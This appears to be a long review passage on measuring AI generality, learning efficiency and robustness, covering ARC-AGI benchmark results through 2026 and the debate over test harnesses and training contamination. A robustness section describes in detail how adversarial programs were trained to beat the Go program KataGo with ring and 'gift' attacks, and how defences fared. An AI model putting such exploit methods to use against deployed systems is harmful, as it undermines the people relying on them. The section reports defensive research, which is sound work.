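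| Agent | Capability | M | 2M − capability² | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: solves only the easier half | 5 | 12.5 | 25 − 25 = 0 | 0 | Infinite |
| B: solves half at every level | 5 | 25 | 50 − 25 = 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C: solves only the harder half | 5 | 37.5 | 75 − 25 = 50 | About 7.1 | About 0.14 |

All three have the same capability, but A is the most general and C the least. Generality is valuable because it makes an agent's results predictable. A perfectly general agent that can solve a task can also solve every easier one, so a tester who finds the difficulty at which it starts to fail can predict its results on other tasks. B's results are much less predictable, since a tester who knows only a task's difficulty can predict them no better than by tossing a coin.

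The ranking could mislead anyone worried about catastrophe, though. C has the lowest generality and no more capability than the others, yet it is the only one of the three agents that reliably solves the hardest tasks. If designing a new pathogen has a difficulty of 9, then A cannot do it, B might, and C can. A safety tester could not learn this from either number and would need to see the right-hand end of the curve itself. Burden and Hernández-Orallo have used capability and generality together to think about risk, but this still reduces a whole curve to two numbers.

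Hard tasks usually contain easy ones, so a system like C may seem unlikely. An animal that cannot recognise food, for example, will not be able to find it. But whether a system looks like C depends on how testers define difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues let testers derive it either from the task itself, for example from the size of a maze or the memory it requires, or from how many other agents fail at the task. Because of Moravec's paradox, this choice can reverse the order of the tasks. A machine that plays grandmaster chess but cannot walk resembles C if testers grade tasks by how many people fail, and A if they grade them by how much computing they take. The result can therefore depend on a human standard through the difficulty scale, even though the formula doesn't include one.

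The measure also depends on which tasks are in the test. If the test contains only chess problems, a program that solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it is perfectly general. Suppose instead that a tenth of the tasks at every difficulty are chess problems, and that a better program solves all of those and nothing else. Its success rate is 0.1 at every difficulty, so its capability is 1 and its spread is 3. Its generality is therefore about 0.33, which is higher than B's, even though B might solve half of the tasks of every kind.

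The comparison is unfair because a low capability limits how large the spread can be, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also offer a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. A scores 1 and C scores −1. B, which is unreliable at everything, and the chess program, which is perfect at one thing, both score 0. The measure shows how evenly an agent's successes are spread over difficulty, so a tester who wants to know how many kinds of task the agent can do must sort the tasks into kinds and look at each one.

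### What the measure found in people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to existing and new test results. They gave 23 mazes of varying difficulty to 496 people, whose average normalised generality was 0.31. About 13% scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so people who solved more mazes did not tend to solve them more or less evenly.

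In a second test, 48 people and 12 computer programs tried to complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series that followed the pattern they were built for but failed simple series that followed a different one. A total score would not show this narrowness.

In a third comparison, people, macaques and six neural networks had to recognise objects in distorted images. People had the highest capability and the highest generality. On the least distorted images, people and macaques always scored above 60%, which none of the networks did consistently. Capability and generality rose together here, with a correlation of 0.92, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the design of the experiment may have caused the correlation.

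In a set of simple environments with rewards to learn from, much like those that Legg and Hutter describe, basic learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells had low generality, because their success depended little on the number of smells. This may be because the number of smells is a poor measure of how difficult the task is for a rat, rather than because the rats were narrow.

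People tended to be more general than the animals and machines, and there was little sign that agents became less general as they became more capable. The machines were mostly small programs, game players and image classifiers, so we can learn little from these results about the chatbots of 2026. The finding that a system can be capable without being general still applies, and jagged systems are an example.

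### Counting domains instead

A simpler approach is to count the areas in which a system works. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of generality for AI agents, above a zero level for systems that can do nothing.

| Level | What the agent can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One specific task, such as a single game | AlphaGo, a program that plays Go |
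| 2 | A group of closely related tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| 3 | Tasks in several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| 4 | Tasks in most human cognitive domains | None given |
| 5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None given |

This scale is much easier to use than either formula, because an official could place most products on it in a few minutes without a difficulty scale or a reference machine. It also directly reflects how many kinds of task a system can do, which the generality measure does not.

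But the scale is imprecise. It has no rule for where one domain ends and the next begins. Driving could be a single domain or several, since a car has to recognise objects, predict what pedestrians will do and plan a route. The scale also doesn't define how well a system must perform to have "mastered" a domain, so two people could disagree about whether a chatbot that often makes mistakes in law has mastered it. Level 3 is very wide, and includes both ChatGPT-3.5, from 2022, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that could operate a computer and carry out longer plans. The two highest levels refer to human tasks, so a system would get no credit there for doing many useful things that no person can do.

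Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not expect generality to capture everything that matters for safety, so they also rate each agent on three more scales: autonomy, or how far it acts without human direction; the complexity of the goals it can pursue; and efficacy, which combines how much it can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. The Waymo car is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but rates two levels higher on both autonomy and efficacy, because it acts without a driver in the physical world, where its mistakes can kill someone directly. The chatbot can affect the world only through the people who read its answers.

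In their scheme, efficacy indicates how much harm an agent could do, and generality indicates how widely the harm could spread. They think specialised agents can cause serious problems in their own domain but are unlikely to cause them across many sectors at once, so rules for a single industry may be enough. General agents can carry a fault from one sector to another, or fail in uses nobody planned for, and may need rules that cover all sectors. This is a sensible starting point, but it assumes domains are fairly separate. An agent that only ran the electricity grid would be at level 1 or 2, but its failure would affect every hospital, bank and water company the grid supplies.

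## Transfer: measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

Suppose two programs play bridge equally well, but one needed ten million practice games and the other needed only the rules and twenty games. Both would get the same credit for bridge on a measure of breadth. Most people would still expect the second to do better at a new card game. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, based a definition of intelligence on this difference in learning efficiency.

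### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can buy it. One way is to supply so much practice that the system has already met something close to every case. Another is to build the solution in, as the people who wrote MYCIN's rules by hand did. With unlimited data or built-in knowledge, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle a new one. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and adjusted for three quantities:

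- Priors are what the system already has when it starts on the task, including anything its programmers wrote in.
- Experience is the practice or data it then receives.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the practice.

The last of these relies on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. The difficulty is the share of a full solution that is missing from the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the practice cases. It ranges from 0, if that program also passes the test, to 1, if the program doesn't help at all.

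Leaving out an average over different courses of training, each task contributes this much to the score:

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average, over all tasks in the chosen scope, of difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose bridge has a difficulty of 0.6 and both programs start with priors of 0.1. The quick learner's experience is 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. The slow learner's experience is 5.9, because the formula counts useful information each time it appears in the data, even if the program fails to absorb it. Its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.1. The two play equally well, but the quick learner's score is twenty times as high.

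As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate a real system's exact score, so the formula is useful mainly as a list of what a fair test has to control.

Chollet also ranked systems by how far they can generalise. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar task, as a spam filter does with new email. He also called this robustness, although it covers only the mildest kinds of distribution shift. Broad generalisation means handling situations the developers did not foresee across a wide family of related tasks, as a household robot would if it could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation, which in 2019 was found only in living things, means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before.

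*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts Chollet's definition and concludes that a more intelligent system must also be more general, since it can acquire a wider range of skills. That follows only if intelligence is measured over a wide range of tasks. A program could learn any card game in minutes and never learn to drive. Chollet avoided this problem by tying every score to a particular scope of tasks. For general AI, he wanted testers to compare systems with people, with both starting from similar basic knowledge.

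The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to it. This doubt matters for safety because a system that learned to design pathogens from a billion examples would be as dangerous as one that learned from ten, though it would score far lower on Chollet's formula. Efficiency matters more after release, because an efficient learner could then acquire a dangerous skill even if its developer's earlier tests had found none.

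### Who does the adapting

Developers can also use human labour to raise a system's skill. When someone rewrites a prompt, adjusts the configuration or retrains a model for a new job, that person does some of the adapting. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) defines a system as narrow in a given setting if a human has to change the system from outside whenever the setting changes in a way that matters. Under this definition, most chatbots are narrow, however many things they can do, because prompt writers and engineers fit them to each new use.

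Kriuk's argument goes too far if it counts every instruction as an adaptation. A new employee also needs someone to explain the job, and that doesn't make the employee narrow. But Kriuk is right that definitions based on learning rarely specify whether a system has "learned" a task when it follows a prompt, when engineers fine-tune it on examples, or only when it does the task without either. A developer can also make a system appear to learn by training it so broadly in advance that little is new to it.

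Kriuk proposes counting the settings that people must choose by hand, and treating a system as more adaptive the fewer it needs. Transferability is one of several scales on which Kriuk would rate such systems. A single number would hide most of what matters about transferability, so it makes more sense to plot performance on a new task against the data and hours of human work used for adaptation. One system might start at 60% with no help and need 10,000 examples to reach 80%. Another might start at 20% and reach 80% after ten examples. The first is better for someone who needs an answer immediately, but the second is better for someone who has time to supply ten examples.

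The curve is also more informative about misuse than a single score, because its left end shows what a casual user could get from the system and its right end shows what a well-funded group could get after months of work. A developer that tests only the left end may wrongly conclude that the system is harmless.

### From puzzles to games without rules

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 definition, and the ARC Prize organisation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs their successors. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as counting and the idea that objects persist, so that wider reading gives no advantage. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits how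 much skill a developer can give a system through training.

Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), noted that language models' scores on ARC-AGI had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet's formula does not include computing power, so it gives no reason to prefer the cheaper result.

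ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) reported a top score of 24% on the hidden puzzles in its 2025 competition. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using a system that ran offline, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

In a much smaller project, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) wrote a program that relies on built-in knowledge and has no neural network. It searches for the shortest set of rules that explains the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time each. In Chollet's terms, its priors came from its programmers and it needed almost no experience.

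ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a player that receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of legal moves, but no explanation of what the shapes are, what the moves do or how to win. In one game, the grid is a maze with guards to fight and moving patrols. The player has to discover this by experimenting, then use what it learned on later levels.

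The score depends on how many moves the player needs. ARC Prize first gave the games to about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of moves among the people who finished it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game without exceeding the baseline, and loses points for levels that it fails or completes in more moves.

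This makes the result a direct comparison with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Goldfeder's group uses people as a reference in much the same way in its concept of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. The human standard is higher than the average tester's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. People who gave up on a level are not counted in that level's baseline, and doing one level quickly does not make up for doing another slowly.

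A tester could drop the human baseline and publish only the number of moves each system took. That would rank the systems but not show whether 400 moves was a lot. The choice of games would still depend on human abilities, because ARC Prize selected games that people can solve with knowledge that people share.

Moves are also only part of what Chollet wanted to count. They measure a player's experience inside the game, but not the vast amount of text and code a model was trained on or a person's years of ordinary life. An exact comparison would have to include both, and nobody knows how to put them on one scale.

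### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on the new games, although models had effectively saturated the two earlier tests. Improvement was slow at first, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by these two models and found three recurring kinds of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

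In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with ARC Prize's official harness, which was the same for every model. The result puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's staff found two causes in the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

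OpenAI changed both settings. The model kept its reasoning, and when the record grew too long, the software summarised it instead of cutting it. OpenAI calls this summarising compaction. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema, in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. This method was somewhat generous because the team reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Even so, the same model, with unchanged weights, had scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games.

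GPT-6 Astra followed in September, with the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% that the AGI Society reported. OpenAI lets users set how much the model reasons before each reply, and ARC Prize found that the effect of this setting depended on what was kept between moves. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, lowering the setting from the maximum to "low" cut the score from 62.7% to 17.5%. With the provider adapter, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, the score never fell below 96.7%, even at the lowest setting, apparently because the model could reuse its earlier conclusions and needed little new reasoning for each move.

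By the end of the year, several companies had models near the top. The table gives scores on ARC Prize's unpublished games. The later standard-harness scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), an account of the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard or official harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
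| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7%* |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

*The starred score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't list the harness. The table's scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match their adapter results, so the starred score is probably an adapter result too.*

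GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the column with the adapter and Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the one without it, so any claim that one model learns new games more efficiently needs to specify the harness.

Smaller models lag far behind on the games, even when they do well on the puzzles. In the same ARC Prize table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the harness, but it is still a reason not to treat either test as a measure of learning in general.

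### Is the harness part of the learner?

ARC Prize argues that its standard harness makes comparisons fair by giving every model the same interface, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and the model only has to decide what to write down. OpenAI replies that its models train and work with their reasoning retained, so a test that removes it measures them in a form nobody uses.

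Both are right, but about different questions. The standard harness shows how well a model handles an unfamiliar way of working, which is a kind of transfer, while the adapter shows the performance customers will get. The higher score is the better guide for estimating danger, because someone who wants to misuse a model will pick whichever harness works best.

It is harder to divide the credit between people and the model when the model uses a harness like Schema. Its developers told the model to form a theory, test it and plan with it, which is much of what the games were meant to measure. By Kriuk's definition, people did that part of the adapting, but they did it only once for all 25 games, and the model still had to discover the rules of each game.

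Astra did some of this unprompted. In ARC Prize's tests, it invented a compact notation to record where objects were and which moves to make next. In another harness, where it could run code, it built a separate set of tools for each game. For the maze, it wrote a route-finder, then added programs for fighting the guards and predicting the patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize's human testers had no such tools, so their results are not directly comparable with that run.

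If models could also write good harnesses, human labour would matter less. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) reports that researchers from Amazon and two German universities tested this on ARC-AGI-3. The models improved their harnesses on development games, but over 2,025 evaluations the average gain on unfamiliar games was 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35, so the true effect could be zero. The models had partly adapted their harnesses to the development games, a failure that ARC-AGI-3 tests for in the models themselves.

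Entries in the competition for small, open systems also still depend a lot on people. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. As it plays, it keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It learns the test games only through these files and its working memory, and its weights do not change in response to the games. Frieder attributes the score to many separate choices about design, training and hardware, and a person had to make each one.

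### Did the labs train on similar games?

Sceptics attribute the rise from 0.51% to 100% to the labs training their models on games like these. In Chollet's formula, such training would increase the model's experience and reduce the generalisation difficulty. The score would be genuine, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model handles something new.

OpenAI trained o3 on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, as Chollet said when announcing its result. ARC Prize's review of 2025 described a model that matched numbers to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, though the prompt had not mentioned colours. The model had very probably been trained on ARC data. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) concluded that reasoning models' performance still depended on what knowledge their training covered, and that this had created new forms of contamination.

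For ARC-AGI-3 the evidence is indirect. ARC Prize (2026) says that models cannot memorise the games because it keeps a set of them hidden. This does prevent memorisation, but a model could still train on similar games. The 25 public games have been available since March, and a lab could use them as templates for thousands more. A model trained that way would have learned habits that help in the hidden games, such as trying each control once first.

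Other evidence suggests that practice cannot explain everything. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13% to 95% on the public games without further training, so it already had most of the necessary ability when its official score was 7.8%. OpenAI also cites a run in which the model completed a random daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. But the model had probably read a lot about the first Slay the Spire, which is years older, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

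Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar improvement on a test unrelated to coloured grids. Its researchers had models play a board game ten times to see whether they got better with practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially. A lab that had trained its models only on ARC-style games would not expect that result.

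Practice on similar games could therefore plausibly explain part of the results. The results support broad generalisation, since the best models can work out the rules of an unseen game within a familiar family, but they don't establish extreme generalisation, because nobody outside the labs knows how familiar the family was. A fairer test would give the hidden games and a modern harness to a model whose training ended before March 2026. If that model also scored above 90%, practice on similar games would be a very unlikely explanation.

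### What a perfect score leaves out

When Astra came close to a perfect score, ARC Prize repeated its warning that such a score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize's games have a definite end and fixed rules, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect. The work of a nurse or a manager has neither a definite end nor fixed rules. The games are also short compared with most jobs, so a system can do well without remembering anything from one week to the next.

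The leading models tended either to miss the point of a game or to understand it and then play with about as few moves as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to finish games but use many more moves than people. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the baseline on average. Move efficiency no longer separates human learning from machine learning on these games, although it was supposed to.

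Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require systems to come up with new ideas rather than just apply known ones. The organisation calls this the "invention gap". Scoring it will be difficult, because testers can count the moves in a game but have no agreed way to measure how new an idea is. The first results should still be informative, because developers will have had no chance to train their models on the tasks.

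## Robustness: what happens when conditions change

Outside games with fixed rules, a system that has learned its task well may still fail when the lighting changes, a supplier redesigns a form, or a rival looks for its weak points. To measure robustness, a tester has to turn a list of such changes into a number.

### The worst case over a stated set

Suppose a camera system reads number plates correctly 99% of the time on dry days, 95% in rain and 60% in snow. Each kind of weather produces a different distribution of images. If the operator cares only about dry days and rain, the system's worst result is 95%. If the operator also cares about snow, the worst result is 60%, although the system has not changed.

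To state this formally, let A be the system, μ a distribution of tasks, and G(A, μ) the system's average performance on tasks drawn from μ. Let S be the set of distributions the system is supposed to withstand. Then:

Robustness of A over S = the lowest value of G(A, μ) for any μ in S

The formula has no value until S is specified, so "robust" has no definite meaning on its own. Majumdar proved that if S contains every possible distribution, the lowest average over any finite list of tasks equals the score on the worst single task, because one of those distributions contains only that task. Being robust to every distribution therefore means never failing at any task. Adding one impossible task to the list, such as reading a plate covered in mud, reduces every system's score to zero.

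Majumdar's own definition starts from a stated family of changes, such as rewording a question or adding noise to an image. Under each change, performance may fall by more than a small margin on only a small share of tasks. A system that always scored zero would pass because its score could not fall, so Majumdar adds a separate requirement for breadth. Majumdar also argues that the guarantee fails if any change in the family harms performance on any share of tasks, however small. That proof works only if the definition allows no exceptions. If it allows them on 5% of tasks, the guarantee still holds when a change harms performance on 3%.

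### Natural shifts and opponents

A car thief might deliberately choose the license plates that are hardest for a camera to read, whereas snow falls on all plates alike. Suppose a system fails in one out of 1,000 equally likely situations. It fails 0.1% of the time if the situations come up at random, but it can fail every time if an opponent chooses the situation.

When conditions shift naturally, an engineer can reasonably give rare conditions less weight. This is unsafe against an opponent, because a rare failure becomes common once somebody finds out how to cause it. If a system passes 1,000 random tests, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about 0.3% of tests like those, but that bound doesn't apply to tests an opponent chooses by searching for failures.

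The set S must also specify what the opponent can do. Any Go program would lose to an opponent with a much better program and unlimited computing power, and the loss would reveal little about its weak points.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by completely surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo.

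This program, the adversary, started by playing random moves. It trained against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak early versions and then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. During training and play it could query KataGo's neural network about any position but had no access to the network's weights. On the board it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

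The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. With 0.13% as much training as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

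Researchers then trained a new adversary against a patched version of KataGo, and it learned a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo rates its own chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to examine 4,096 positions before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

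Yet the adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. This player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Go players had been practising with KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

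### The defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

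In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one of the other two, an attacker and KataGo took turns improving for nine rounds. For the second, the researchers built a new Go program with a transformer, the kind of neural network that chatbots use. KataGo's developer had suggested that its older kind of network misread large rings of stones because it judged groups by local patterns. The new program played at about the level of top professionals.

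| Program under attack | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after practice on ring positions | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after practice on more positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
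| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker take two stones and then cannot take one back, because a rule forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. The other attacks are variations on the ring. People see little difference between these variations and easily defend against all of them, but training against one variation did not protect KataGo against the next.

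The defences did make attacks harder. FAR.AI, the research institute behind the second study, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the new ring's success rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. But real attackers adapt, and several of the new ones took less than a tenth as much computing to train as the program they beat.

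They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against copies of itself may rarely meet the positions that a strange, weak opponent creates, so such an opponent is a distribution shift for KataGo.

KataGo's developers have since released transformer networks of their own. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that these networks analyse games significantly better at the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. This improvement in ordinary strength is weak evidence that ring attacks no longer work, because the earlier transformer program lost 78% of its games to such an attack.

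### Superhuman skill without robustness

KataGo's robustness depends on which opponents are considered. Against human professionals who play in the usual way, its lowest win rate is close to 100%. If we include every opponent that someone could train with 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, its lowest win rate is below 3%, even when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Before 2022, KataGo would have looked as robust as the chess program Stockfish. Its superhuman skill against professionals is weak evidence of how it performs against the wider set of opponents.

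Nobody can compute perfect play in Go, so Tseng and colleagues propose three more realistic standards. A robust program should not make game-losing mistakes that a human would avoid, it should take an attacker a great deal of computing to learn to beat, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses when given more time per move. None of the defended programs met the first standard.

People can adapt to an attack while it is happening, an advantage that has little to do with Go. The attackers trained on a huge number of games against an opponent that never changed, but a person who lost three rings in a row would start to watch for them. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates the program while attackers are still learning, which would make robustness depend partly on how fast the program learns. If a model's weights are public, though, anyone can download it and attack the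 same frozen copy for months.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it plays far better than any human and trains by competing against an opponent.

### What a robust agent must know about causes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent can stay robust across a wide class of changes only if it has learned what causes what.

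Regret is the gap between an agent's average score and the best average score possible in the same conditions with the same information. If the best possible doctor would cure 80 of 100 patients and another cures 77, the second doctor's regret is three patients per hundred.

A causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. It can predict what happens when somebody intervenes, which correlations alone cannot do. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle up will not prevent the storm.

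The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not itself change the facts that make it right or wrong.
- The best decision depends on the conditions.
- A shift either fixes a variable at some value or changes it by a rule that ignores the other variables. It may do so only with a certain probability.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot practise under it.
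- The agent's regret stays low under every such shift to any of the variables.

An example shows how the proof works. A repair robot must decide, without opening the machine, whether to replace a part. It scores 1 if it replaces a faulty part or leaves a working one in place, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter wants to find out what the robot has learned about the machine's cooling fan.

1. The experimenter switches the fan off in every machine, and the robot replaces the part.
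2. The experimenter swaps a growing share of the parts, chosen at random, for sound ones, and tells the robot the share. A perfect robot stops replacing parts when the chance of a fault falls to one half. If it stops at a share of 37.5%, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so the original chance of a fault, p, was 80%.
3. The experimenter starts again with the fan on in every machine, and now the robot leaves the part alone. This time the experimenter swaps in faulty parts. If the robot starts replacing parts at a share of 37.5%, then 0.375 + 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p was 20%.

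The experimenter therefore learned from the robot's choices that the fan cuts faults from 80% to 20%, without opening a machine or looking inside the robot. A record that machines with running fans have fewer faults would not have been enough to show this, because people might switch off the fans in faulty machines.

Richens and Everitt proved that choices like these reveal the whole causal diagram for everything that influences the score, except in environments where the numbers cancel out exactly. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimates less accurate. When regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missed.

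The theorem requires low regret under every intervention on every relevant variable, a very strong condition that no one has shown a chatbot meets. It also doesn't cover shifts that introduce entirely new variables, such as a disease that was unknown when the designers built the system, as Legionnaires' disease was for MYCIN.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to find low-regret decisions. But the agent may still be unable to do the calculation. KataGo's search, for example, uses the exact rules of Go, which are a perfect model of what each move does to the board. It still loses to the ring strategy because it cannot examine every line of play.

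### What an agent with many goals must know

A second theorem concerns new goals instead of new conditions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. Other researchers use the term more loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it can refer to video generators, learned simulators and even rules for choosing actions.

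The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of situations, fixed probabilities, and some route from every situation to every other. The agent can see everything and does not choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the store room, then press the button and have the door open", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 50% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

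An experimenter can extract the model by offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. The agent's first move commits it either to the goal that the door opens at most 60 times in the next 100 tries or to the goal that it opens more than 60 times. A good agent picks the second. The experimenter repeats the offer with higher numbers until the agent switches to the first goal, which a perfect agent does at 70, and infers the probability from the switching point.

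For a true probability P, the error in the estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a model.

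The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event's true probability P is 0.001, the error for goals of 101 steps can be almost 0.005, nearly five times as large. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating a one-in-a-thousand disaster as impossible.

"Contains" here means only that someone could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. The theorem does not show that the agent uses them to plan.

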